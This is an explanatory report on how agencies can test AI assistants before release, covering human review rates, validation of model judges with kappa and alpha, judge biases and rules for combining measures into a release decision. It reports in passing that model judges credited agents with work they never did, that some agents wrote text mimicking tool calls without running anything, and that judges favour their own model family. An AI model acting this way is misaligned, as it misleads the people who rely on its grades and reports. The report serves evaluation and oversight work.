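The test has to use the kind of cases that staff will receive, which are harder than average for the assistant. The published results imply that about 55% of the audits that Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 sent to review already had the right verdict. If reviewers wrongly override 5% of correct verdicts and correct a share k of the wrong ones, review success is h = 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45k. To reach the assumed 0.9, reviewers would have to correct 84% of the errors. GPT-5.4 breaks even if they correct about 63%, and Sonnet 5 if they correct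 about 34%. The physicians who caught a third of the errors in patient messages would fall just short even for Sonnet 5. Auditing records is a different task, and reviewers who repeat the whole audit may do better than those who only check a draft, but they would also take longer.

Reviewers' success rate can also fall as they check more cases. READY's case study keeps h constant, so extra review always helps as long as h is higher than a. Wu and colleagues argue that people can't keep up case-by-case checking of large volumes of AI advice. Suppose staff review 30% of cases with a success rate of 0.90, and the assistant gets 84% of the rest right. Reliability is then 0.86. If the agency doubles the share reviewed to 60%, the assistant may get 88% of its remaining cases right, but if the tired reviewers' success rate falls to 0.80, reliability drops to 0.83. The team should repeat its planted-error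 test at several daily volumes to find where extra review starts to lower reliability.

The review burden also depends on what counts as a right answer. The results above count an audit as right if its verdict is right. In 21.9% of the runs, the system made a disqualifying mistake in the process, sometimes despite reaching a correct verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted such runs as failures, the average review burden across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the burden for two Gemini Flash systems rose from about 38% to 100%.

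Stated confidence is also a coarse signal. The models used between 5 (Gemini-3.1-Pro) and 36 (GPT-5.4-mini) different values, and the Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Chatrath and colleagues compared using confidence alone with a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to review and used confidence only for the rest. The rule needed slightly less review on average, 48.9% of cases instead of 53.0%, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for definite ones. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks, but the type of answer is worth testing as a signal. A benefits agency could try sending staff every reply that states an appeal deadline, and using the assistant's confidence to choose among the others.

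## Checking the people and models that do the grading

Every measure in a packet depends on a grader. Even in a planted-error test, a grader has to decide which final replies are right. Any mistakes the grader makes become mistakes in the result.

### Choosing a grader for each measure

A grader can be a fixed rule (a program that compares an output with a known answer or a log), a model judge or an expert. Commey recommends fixed rules for structured outputs, and an expert or a model judge with a rubric (written grading criteria) for open text. Commey's rough figures put the cost of grading 1,000 outputs at about a cent with exact matching, $10 to $50 with a model judge and more than $1,000 with people.

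| Measure | Suitable grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Path chosen, tools called, transfers made | Fixed rule | The log records them |
| Whether a quotation appears in the source | Fixed rule | A program can search for it |
| Whether a passage supports a claim | Model judge, checked by experts | It takes reading, and there are many claims |
| Whether an answer contains the necessary items | Model judge with a list, checked by experts | The wording varies, but the list is fixed |
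| How severe an error is | Experts | It takes professional judgement |

Many tests combine different kinds of graders. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 233 tasks for AI agents. Fixed rules score 125 of them, a model judge scores 73, and both contribute to the scores for the other 35.

### Validating a model judge

A team can check a model judge in five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of answers from every system under comparison. If it contains few wrong answers, add more and record them separately.
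2. Have at least two experts grade each answer with the judge's rubric. They should not know which system wrote it, what the judge decided or what the other expert thinks.
3. For each measure, compute how well the experts agree with each other, then how well the judge agrees with them.
4. Count false passes (wrong answers that the judge accepts) separately from false alarms (right answers that it rejects).
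5. Compare the results with limits set before the grading began. If the judge misses a limit, experts take over that measure, or the team revises the judge's instructions and tests it on new answers.

Some studies skip blind grading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts read the judge's assessments and said whether they were sound. This is quicker, but people who see a judge's verdict first may be inclined to accept it, like the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions.

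### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, the share of answers on which two graders give the same grade, can make a poor judge look good. Suppose an expert and a judge both grade 200 answers from a benefits assistant.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 176 | 6 | 182 |
| Expert fails | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

They agree on 180 answers, or 90%. But the judge passed 14 of the 18 wrong answers, so it is of little use for finding errors. A judge that passed every answer would have a higher agreement rate, 91%.

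Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same pass rate but assigned grades at random. Here the expert passes 91% and the judge 95%, so pₑ = 0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.869. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.869)/(1 − 0.869), or 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly labelled "substantial", but that label does not show whether a judge is safe to use for a particular decision.

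Kappa also depends on how common wrong answers are. A judge that passes 95% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.75 if half the answers are wrong, but only 0.55 if 5% are. The packet should therefore include the four counts as well as kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even if some skip some answers. It is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 4, alpha can treat a 3 and a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 and a 4. Weighted kappa does the same for two graders.

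The choice of kappa version can change the conclusion. In *RECITE* (2026), a GPT-4o judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.69 with experts on a 0–4 scale but an ordinary kappa of 0.29 on a yes-or-no scale. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), which tests how models refuse harmful requests, the judge did better on yes-or-no criteria than on ratings from 1 to 5, partly because the study used ordinary kappa, which counts a near miss as a full disagreement. These results therefore don't show which kind of scale suits model judges better.

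Raw agreement and kappa should also be calculated on the same answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. The better judges had a raw agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48. The correction for chance can't explain the whole gap, because pₑ would have to be about 71%, far too high for verdicts spread evenly over "A", "B" and "tie". Much of the gap is probably there because the raw figure left out the pairs that people had called a tie.

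### How much agreement to require

A reasonable standard is that the judge should agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applies this standard to three measures graded by five experts. On the validity of a proposed law, for example, the judge's kappa with the experts' combined label was 0.82, and kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The comparison slightly favours the judge, since a combined label is usually more stable than one person's grades.

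Other model judges agree with people less than people agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human graders had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, while the model judge had 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other.

The standard is too easy to meet if the experts disagree. In *RECITE*, kappas between experts ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, so a judge's agreement with the experts could be only moderate and still fall within that range. A team should therefore also set a minimum for agreement between experts and a maximum for the share of severe errors that the judge passes.

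Published results in healthcare vary too much for a team to assume that its own judge will do well. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 and compared the most commonly reported measures.

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
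| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

One of these studies reported a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Correlation differs from both measures, because a judge that scores every answer one point too high can still correlate perfectly with the experts.

Agreement tended to be higher on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics and lower on subjective ones such as counselling. It could also fall sharply when the material changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. A judge's validation sample therefore needs to include answers with deliberate errors as well as typical answers.

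### One judge, two measures

A judge can be adequate for one measure and poor for another. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested JAMN Bot, an assistant that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored its answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Measure | People's average | Judge's average | Alpha among the people | Kappa, judge and people |
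|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.894 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.687 | 0.14 |

The judge's average score for groundedness was very close to the human graders' average. It gave clearly higher scores than they did for correctness, and matched their correctness scores on only 18 of the 43 answers. A team that validated this judge on groundedness alone would wrongly trust its correctness scores.

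Even on groundedness, where their averages were similar, the judge and the people gave the same score to only 28 of the 39 answers they both graded. The judge may be good enough to estimate an overall rate, but a team that wants to find and repair the ungrounded answers would need a better one.

### False passes and false alarms

Model judges are often too lenient. In *BLUEX v2*, most of the judge's errors were false passes, which the researchers consider preferable in a test meant for ranking models. For a release decision, false passes are more dangerous than false alarms, because a false pass hides a fault that may reach callers, while a false alarm mainly takes an expert's time to check.

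Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and tested whether models noticed that information was missing. Four judges and two independent clinicians graded 50 of the answers, and the clinicians did not know which model had written each one. The judges passed between 66% and 84% of the answers, while one clinician passed 52% and the other 70%. All four judges were therefore more lenient than the stricter clinician, but not all were more lenient than the other.

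Some of the cuts had removed nothing important, or had left a task such as rewriting a letter. Afrasyab, who is also a physician, identified 28 answers where clinical information really was missing. The judges were more lenient on these answers, which mattered most for safety. Their average pass rate was 29 points above that of a panel of Afrasyab and the two clinicians, compared with 21 points above on all 50 answers.

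### Passing scores without evidence

A judge can also give credit for work that an assistant never did. Liu and colleagues found this in OmniStepBench, where a model judge contributed to the scores of 4,096 runs. Fixed rules flagged 182 positive scores that had little evidence behind them, for example because a required file was missing. A second judge from a different model family then read the logs and found 143 of these scores unsupported, and the researchers set those to zero.

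| What happened | Commercial models | Models run locally | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of room | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| The judge mistook the reference answer for the agent's | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but ran nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 3 | 1 | 4 |

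In one case, a model had to find unusual values in a table and answered that there were none. The rubric listed two, and the judge credited the model with finding both, although the judge had read about them only in the rubric.

The 143 cases are 3.5% of the runs that the judge helped score, but there could be more false passes, because the audit looked only at flagged scores. The audit also couldn't correct scores that were too low. Human experts scored a sample of 100 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.098 before the audit and 0.049 after it.

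For a benefits assistant, this suggests running the fixed rules, such as the log check for transfers, before any judge sees the transcript.

### A good judge can rank two systems wrongly

In OmniStepBench, 124 of the 143 unsupported scores went to the 12 local models and 19 to the 30 commercial ones. Without the audit, the judge would have made the local models look better relative to the commercial ones. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it combines the errors on all systems.

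Suppose an agency compares two assistants, P and Q, on 1,000 questions each. The judge marks 2% of each assistant's right answers as wrong. It also marks 10% of P's wrong answers as right, but 60% of Q's, perhaps because Q writes more fluently.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 850 |
| Right answers that the judge passes | 882 | 833 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 10 | 90 |
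| Pass rate according to the judge | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| True rate | 90% | 85% |

The judge grades about 93% of the 2,000 answers correctly, but its errors make Q appear three points better than P when Q is actually five points worse.

If p is an assistant's true pass rate, f is the judge's false alarm rate and g is its false pass rate, the measured pass rate is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g. This exceeds the true rate by (1 − p)g − pf, which is −0.8 points for P and +7.3 points for Q, so the comparison between them is off by 8.1 points.

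If f and g are the same for both assistants, and the judge is better than chance, the ranking stays correct but the measured gap shrinks to (1 − f − g) times the true gap. With f at 2% and g at 60% for both, a true gap of five points is measured as 1.9 points. A team might then dismiss an important difference as too small to matter.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives this relationship and tests it on comparisons between prompts. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. The scorer had an F1 of 0.92 on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but the share of sound responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 3% to 33% across six prompts. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain this spread.

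Crayton provides stronger evidence in a second test, which used 300 matched cases to compare a neutral follow-up with one that expressed certainty in the model's knowledge. The second follow-up raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to a separate rater, a rise that chance could explain. Two other comparisons pointed the same way with both graders. The test shows that the result depends on the grader, but it doesn't show that the smaller figure is right, because the separate rater was also a language model.

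The version of JAMN Bot that students would use runs on a compressed model, which is cheaper. When Farinas and colleagues tested an uncompressed version, human graders' average correctness score rose from 1.240 to 1.434, but the model judge's average rose only from 1.442 to 1.481. A university relying on the judge could therefore conclude that the cheaper version was almost as good. The people graded one run of the uncompressed version and the judge's figure averages three, but chance differences between runs were too small to explain all of the difference between the two increases.

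If the team knows f and g for each system, it can estimate the true pass rate as (measured rate − g)/(1 − f − g). For Q this gives (0.923 − 0.60)/0.38, or 85%. But the estimate is sensitive to g. It would be 88% if the team had measured g as 50%, and 80% if the team had measured g as 70%. When Crayton applied this kind of correction to one of the comparisons, the 95% interval ran from −15 to +20 points.

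It is safer to have experts grade both assistants' answers to the same questions and check whether the difference remains. The sample should be random. In Crayton's study, 96% of the scorer's flags for the neutral prompt were correct in the balanced sample, but only 67% were correct in a sample chosen for difficulty.

### Known biases

A judge may favour answers from its own model family. Higher scores for its own family than for others don't prove this, because the family's answers may be better or the judge may be lenient with everyone. Afrasyab separated these effects with a statistical model of 800 grades, given by four judges to answers from four models, one from each judge's company. A preference for the same company remained, and it was large enough that excluding each model's same-company judge changed which model looked safest. But four companies allow only 24 ways to pair judges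 with models, so the test could not have produced very strong evidence.

The JAMN Bot study could not determine whether GPT-5.4 favors itself when judging. GPT-5.4 ranked itself first among seven models, but two outside judges also ranked it first, and its lead was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The simplest precaution is to use judges from model families not under test, and to use the same judges for every system.

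Some judges give so many top scores that they can't distinguish good systems from excellent ones. One of the outside judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the three best models averages of 1.97, 1.93 and 1.88 out of 2. In *PsychoSafe*, the judge scored the psychological quality of responses 0.56 and 0.94 points higher than two human raters did on a five-point scale. Splitting a broad score into specific yes-or-no items or using harder test cases can help.

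Judges can also mistake good writing for good content. Li and colleagues describe healthcare studies in which judges rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, took clear organisation for completeness, and treated a confident tone as a sign of expertise. Length alone seems to matter less than it once did, since Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between their judges' choices and the answers' relative length. To test for bias towards polished writing, a team can give the judge pairs of answers with the same facts, one polished and one plain, and pairs in which the polished answer contains an error.

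Repeating the grading does not reveal a judge's bias. Norman and colleagues found two judge models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that each gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but the order of the answers strongly influenced those verdicts. A team that asks a judge to compare two answers should have it grade each pair in both orders.

A judge's results on a public benchmark are no substitute for these checks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers.

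### When the experts disagree

Low agreement between experts can mean that the rubric is unclear or that the question is contested. In the dangerous-goods study, the same two experts had a kappa of 0.79 on whether the judge's scores were valid, but only 0.12 on the quality of its explanations. They gave the same rating to 66% of the explanations, when chance alone would have produced 61%.

To find the cause, the team can ask the experts to explain their disagreements. If one expert fails every answer that omits a form's name and the other doesn't think it matters, the rubric needs a rule about forms. If both read the rubric the same way but disagree about whether a patient can safely wait until tomorrow, the question itself is contested. The team then rewrites the rubric and has the experts separately grade new answers.

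If agreement rises with the new rubric, the old one was probably the problem. The packet should include the new rubric and the agreement reached with it, and experts should regrade any results that relied on the old one. Such a revision might have improved the low agreement about grounding in the Howard University study.

If agreement stays low, the packet should give the share of disputed answers and the result by each expert's standard, because a manager needs to know about the dispute and an average would hide it. *RECITE* found that experts still differed when they all used a fixed rubric. In Afrasyab's study, an assistant held to a 60% floor would pass according to one clinician and fail according to the other.

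The way a team combines the experts' grades can also make a judge look better than it is. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%. When experts disagree, matching one of them doesn't show that the judge is right. The packet should therefore state which reference the judge had to match, and the team should leave disputed answers to people.

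## Combining the measures into a release decision

After checking its graders, a team still needs a rule for turning the results into a decision. Two sensible rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an agency is choosing between two benefits assistants, P and Q.

| Measure | P | Q | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Claim support | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Urgent routing | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
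| Safe handling of faults | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Reviewer catch rate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.914 | 0.912 | |

P has the higher mean and does better on four of the five measures, but it sends only 80% of urgent callers to a person, below the floor of 95%. Q meets every floor, at least on these figures.

Published schemes mostly use one or more of four rules.

| Rule | Condition for release | Typical error |
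|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | The weighted sum reaches a pass mark | Good results make up for a dangerous one |
| Floors | Every measure reaches its own minimum | A good assistant fails one of many tests by bad luck |
| Automatic failure | Certain named events never occur in the test | The outcome depends on how many cases the team ran and how it defined the event |
| Net value | Among assistants that pass the floors, this one has the highest value after costs | The prices are wrong, or leave out someone's loss |

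### Weighted averages

A weighted average is S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ, where each mᵢ is a result, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With five equal weights, an assistant that never sends an urgent caller to a human can still score 0.80 if it is perfect at everything else.

Adjusting the weights doesn't help much. P comes first if urgent routing has 20% of the weight and the other four measures share the rest equally, but Q comes first if urgent routing has 21%. Few managers could justify choosing one of these weights over the other.

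*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calculates how far a verdict depends on such choices. In one analysis, a system has four scores, each −1, 0 or 1, and passes only if its weighted total is above zero under every permitted set of weights. A system with three scores of 1 and one of −1 passes only if each criterion must have more than a sixth of the weight, because the three positive scores then always have more than half the weight between them. If any criterion may have all the weight, a single negative score blocks release, so the rule works like a minimum score on every criterion.

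A geometric mean, which multiplies the results instead of adding them, penalises low scores more heavily. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* uses one to limit how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The geometric mean still puts P first, at 0.912 against 0.910. Each assistant has one score of 0.80, and the formula treats that score the same whether it is for urgent routing or for something else.

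Drug trials have a similar problem when they combine outcomes such as heart attack, stroke and death into one measure. The US drug regulator's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) warns that a treatment can improve the combined result while making the most serious outcome worse. In a kidney trial it describes, 52% of patients' first events were a doubling in the blood level of one substance, and 29% were deaths. The guidance recommends that researchers report each component as well as the combined result.

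A team that needs weights can at least base them on evidence. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scheme for finance, suggests several methods, including asking experts to compare the measures in pairs, or recording which outputs reviewers accept and calculating the weights that best predict their decisions. The second method would also copy the reviewers' mistakes, such as a tendency to accept fluent text.

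### The LLM Readiness Harness

Maiorano's harness combines a weighted average with a stricter test. The average has three sets of weights, one each for organisations that care most about cost, risk or response time.

| Measure | Cost first | Risk first | Response time first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Faithfulness to sources | 15% | 20% | 15% |
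| Retrieval | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Cost | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Response time | 10% | 15% | 30% |

The average hides large differences here too. On the finance questions, with response time prioritized, gpt-5.2 was about half as faithful to its sources as gpt-4.1-mini (0.387 against 0.777), but its readiness score was only 0.10 lower. Maiorano also tried three alternatives to the published weights. One left the top-ranked run unchanged in all ten comparisons, and another changed it in all six that involved document search.

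Policy compliance never has more than a quarter of the weight, so the harness also makes it a hard gate. A version that fails the policy check, for example by asking customers for their passwords, can't pass, whatever its score. To test the gate, Maiorano altered the instructions of an assistant that sorts support tickets. One change biased its routing, and the other removed important safety rules.

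| Tickets | Change | Policy compliance | Routing accuracy | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Biased routing | 96.7% → 88.3% | 28.3% → 35.0% | Rejected |
| Customer support | Safety rules removed | 96.7% → 0% | 28.3% → 35.0% | Rejected |
| IT | Biased routing | 93.3% → 91.5% | 38.3% → 37.3% | Rejected |
| IT | Safety rules removed | 93.3% → 0% | 38.3% → 40.0% | Rejected |

Three of the four altered versions routed more tickets correctly than the original, so a check of routing accuracy alone would have let them through. The test is less informative about small changes. Each run had about 60 tickets, and the drop from 93.3% to 91.5% is one more violation, which could easily be chance. Maiorano did not try a harmless change, so the results don't show how often the gate would reject a sound version. The gate also compares each version with the previous one, which broke a policy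 on 3% to 7% of the tickets, so a high-stakes service would need an absolute limit as well.

The harness has a more serious weakness when a measure is missing. It then divides the weighted sum by the weights that remain:

R = (sum of wᵢmᵢ for the measures present) / (sum of wᵢ for the measures present)

In the document-search tests, task success and policy compliance did not apply, so the harness dropped them from the score. In the risk-first scenario, this raised the combined share of cost and response time from 25% to 42%. Maiorano lists the missing measures beside each score and warns against comparing scores across tasks, but someone who sees only the score won't know what it leaves out.

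Rescaling is reasonable if a measure doesn't apply, but it rewards the omission if the measure applies and nobody took it. For example, if the agency never tests urgent routing, P's mean rises from 0.914 to 0.943, because urgent routing was its worst result.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for document-search assistants in which missing evidence can never count as a pass and instead leads to manual review or a verdict of "not evaluable". The same applies to a malformed score from a model judge. Recording that score as zero would make the judge's failure look like a terrible answer, and adjusting it to fit the scale could turn an error into a pass.

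### Floors

Under a floor rule, the agency releases an assistant only if Lᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every measure i, where Lᵢ is the lower confidence bound and fᵢ is the floor. P clearly fails on urgent routing. Q's result is harder to judge because 0.97 is only an estimate.

If Q sent 97 of 100 urgent callers to a person, the lower bound, calculated as for any other test, is about 92.4%. This is below the 95% floor, so the result is inconclusive. If Q sent 388 of 400 urgent callers to a person, also 97%, the bound is just over 95% and Q passes. The agency should plan a new test of 400 calls instead of adding calls to the first test until the bound is high enough.

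Even then, an assistant with a true rate of 97% would pass only about 58% of the time, because 13 failures in 400 calls would be too many. With 1,000 calls, it would pass about 94% of the time. The other measures need the same check. For example, to show that a catch rate of 0.80 is reliably above 0.75, the agency would have to plant about 220 errors.

Floors can catch a fault that users' requests don't reveal. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano's companion study, followed a marketing assistant through 38 test runs. The study required at least 80% task success, 90% of context preserved in long conversations, 95% safety and 80% evidence coverage, which was the share of answers that cited a source when they needed one. It also required response times below 15 seconds for 95% of requests.

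The first two runs had 100% task success but only 50% evidence coverage. The gate rejected both, although their four percentage scores averaged 87%. Without the evidence floor, it would have released both. That comparison is partly circular, because low evidence coverage was also the reason for classing these runs as severe failures. But it shows that task success and the other measures did not reveal the missing citations.

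The gate holds a version for staff to examine if a measure misses its floor, and rejects the version if the measure falls below 70% of that floor. This rejection limit is 56% for evidence coverage. For safety, the same formula gives 66.5%, so the gate would only hold a version that failed a third of its safety tests. A benefits agency should set the rejection limit for each measure separately.

### Automatic failures

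Some events are bad enough that a single occurrence in testing blocks release, whatever the system's scores. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) applies such a rule to AI systems that support people caring for relatives. A system fails automatically if it misses an explicit sign of a crisis, gives medical advice, gives harmful information, or encourages emotional dependence on the AI. Otherwise, it passes if it scores at least 70% overall, goes to manual review if it scores from 50% to just under 70%, and fails if it scores lower.

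Madad ran four models through 17 scripted conversations each. The overall score was a weighted average of five measures, three of which are not shown here.

| Model | Overall | Safety (mainly crisis detection) | Compliance with limits on medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 75.9% | 27.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 73.0% | 11.8% | 88.2% |
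| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.4% | 44.8% | 17.6% |

Three models reached the 70% pass mark but missed most signs of a crisis. Claude detected the most crises but came last overall, partly because it often gave prohibited advice. All four models had some automatic failures, so none would pass.

The rule is also supposed to set the score of a failed conversation to zero, but the published averages can't have included those zeros. Three of the models gave prohibited advice in most conversations, so the zeros would have kept their averages below 50%. A packet should report automatic failures separately so that readers don't have to work out whether the average includes them.

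These models date from 2025, and the only judge was another language model, whose scores Madad had not yet compared with human scores. The results are therefore weak evidence about current assistants, but they illustrate how much an average can hide.

Defining a banned event needs as much care as deciding to ban it. InvisibleBench based its medical limits on an Illinois law and counts "talk to doctor about adjusting medications" as a violation, though many clinicians would call that good advice. An assistant that avoids all such advice may leave out something a caregiver needs.

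A rule that allows zero events gets harder to pass as the test gets longer. An assistant that commits a banned act in one call in 1,000 has a 10% chance of failing a test of 100 calls and a 63% chance of failing a test of 1,000, so a vendor could improve its odds of passing by running a shorter test. The packet should therefore give the upper bound on the true event rate beside any result of zero events.

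### Net value among the assistants that pass

If several assistants pass, the agency can choose the one that does the most good for its cost. Abbas and colleagues propose a measure for this, risk-adjusted deployment efficiency (RADE):

RADE = U − λC

Here U is the average value of the requests that end correctly, C is the average cost per request, and λ converts costs into units of value. If both are in dollars, λ is 1. C includes computing, retries, human review and the expected damage from failures. The expected damage is the sum of pₖLₖ over the kinds of failure k, where pₖ is the probability of a failure of kind k and Lₖ is the damage it does.

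This sum includes only failures whose monetary cost can be defensibly estimated, such as a refund issued in error or wasted staff time. The probability of each severe failure, such as a dangerous clinical error or a leak of sensitive data, must instead stay within a limit, pₖ ≤ εₖ. A system that exceeds any limit is rejected, however much value it produces. READY has a similar structure, since it searches for the cheapest amount of review that meets a reliability target.

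Suppose the agency also tests a cheaper assistant, R, and both Q and R meet every minimum requirement. A correctly completed call is worth $5, a human review costs $2, and an ordinary error, such as giving the wrong office hours, costs $6 in staff and caller time.

| Per call | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of calls completed correctly | 90% × $5 = $4.50 | 88% × $5 = $4.40 | 84% × $5 = $4.20 |
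| Computing and retries | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| Human review | 25% × $2 = $0.50 | 30% × $2 = $0.60 | 20% × $2 = $0.40 |
| Ordinary errors | 4% × $6 = $0.24 | 5% × $6 = $0.30 | 9% × $6 = $0.54 |
| Net value | $3.56 | $3.30 | $3.21 |
| Clears every floor | No | Yes | Yes |

P has the highest net value but misroutes a fifth of urgent callers, so the agency chooses Q. R would be better than Q if the price of an ordinary error were below $3.75. Abbas and colleagues recommend showing results for a range of values of λ when people disagree on the exchange rate, and the same approach would work for disputed prices.

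Dividing value by cost, rather than subtracting cost from value, can favour a system that does very little. In Abbas and colleagues' example, one system completes 20% of requests correctly at a cost of $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10. Each correct completion is worth $1. The ratio is 20 for the first system and 9 for the second, but value minus cost is $0.19 for the first and $0.80 for the second. An operator who wants the work done would choose the second. The ratio also depends on where the scale of value starts, so adding the same amount to every system's value can change how the systems rank by ratio but not how they rank by value minus cost.

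Net value can still mislead if it counts only the operator's losses. A wrong payment date might cost a caller a late fee but cost the agency nothing. Abbas and colleagues want L to include the damage to everyone affected. If a harm falls on people who never accepted the risk, or if its price is a guess, they limit its probability by default. They also argue that the operator shouldn't set the prices and limits alone, because it benefits from low prices and loose limits. They want each limit to hold for every affected group as well as on average.

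### Applying the rules in order

An agency can use all four rules if it applies them in a fixed order. It first checks that every required result exists, then looks for automatic failures, then compares the lower bounds with the floors. It uses net value or an average only to choose among the assistants that remain. In the example, P fails the comparison with the floors, and Q remains a candidate once the larger test is complete.

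CM-LRS gives a system seven scores from 0 to 5 and requires an average of at least 4, no score below 3, and no score of 0 or 1. The last condition is redundant because 0 and 1 are already below 3. A team could make it useful by repairing and retesting systems whose lowest score is 2, and dropping those with any score of 0 or 1.

In Zeloni and colleagues' system, certain critical failures, such as a leak of personal data, block a release even if someone has mistakenly set the relevant check to "observe only", an error that would be easy to miss.

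### Objections to several measures

A fair criticism of multi-metric evaluation is that more measures give a vendor more good numbers to advertise. A vendor selling P could mention the four measures on which P beats Q and leave out urgent routing. The remedy is to name the measures and floors before the test and report every result. FDA similarly requires drug companies to specify their main outcomes and planned analyses in advance. The EU's AI Act also calls for testing high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

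The exact level of a floor is arbitrary, as critics also point out, since an assistant at 94.9% is hardly more dangerous than one at 95.1%. But a weighted average needs a pass mark and a set of weights, which are no less arbitrary and harder to interpret. Komarla and Szymanski, who also set a floor for each measure, call a threshold "a number somebody has to defend". People can debate a floor because they can work out what it permits. If a phone line receives 20,000 urgent calls a year, an assistant can fail to put up to 1,000 of them through to a person at once and still meet a floor of 95%.

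*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* gives a reason for each of its floors. Task success had been about 92% to 95% before the study, so the floor of 80% left a margin for harder tests. That reasoning suits a gate meant to catch sudden faults in a working system, but it doesn't show that 80% is good enough for users. A team should also check whether a small change in a floor would alter the decision. P fails with any urgent-routing floor above 80%, and Q, even with 400 calls, would fail with a floor of 96%.

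Strict floors can also keep out useful systems, and exams show how often this might happen. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied a medical course at Heidelberg in which students must pass three separate exams. From the results of 147 students, they estimated that 5.3% would fail at least one exam, although only 2.3% were truly below the standard. Of those who failed, only an estimated 36% were truly below it. The exams were fairly reliable, but so few students were unqualified that most of those who failed were qualified students who did badly by chance.

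Letting candidates retake a test increases the chance that unqualified ones pass. Heidelberg's students could retake each exam twice. If they learned nothing between attempts, about half of the unqualified students would eventually pass. An agency that reruns a failed test on an unchanged assistant likewise increases the chance of approving an unqualified one.

Zeloni and colleagues used a simulation to measure the drawbacks of a stricter release rule. The simple rule released a new version if its observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the current version's. The stricter rule withheld release if the calculated probability that the new version was truly more than 3 points worse was 40% or higher. The table shows how often each rule released the new version.

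| True change in pass rate | Simple rule, 20 cases | Strict gate, 20 cases | Simple rule, 200 cases | Strict gate, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 41.8% | 33.0% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| None | 59.7% | 51.4% | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| 5 points better | 76.7% | 71.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

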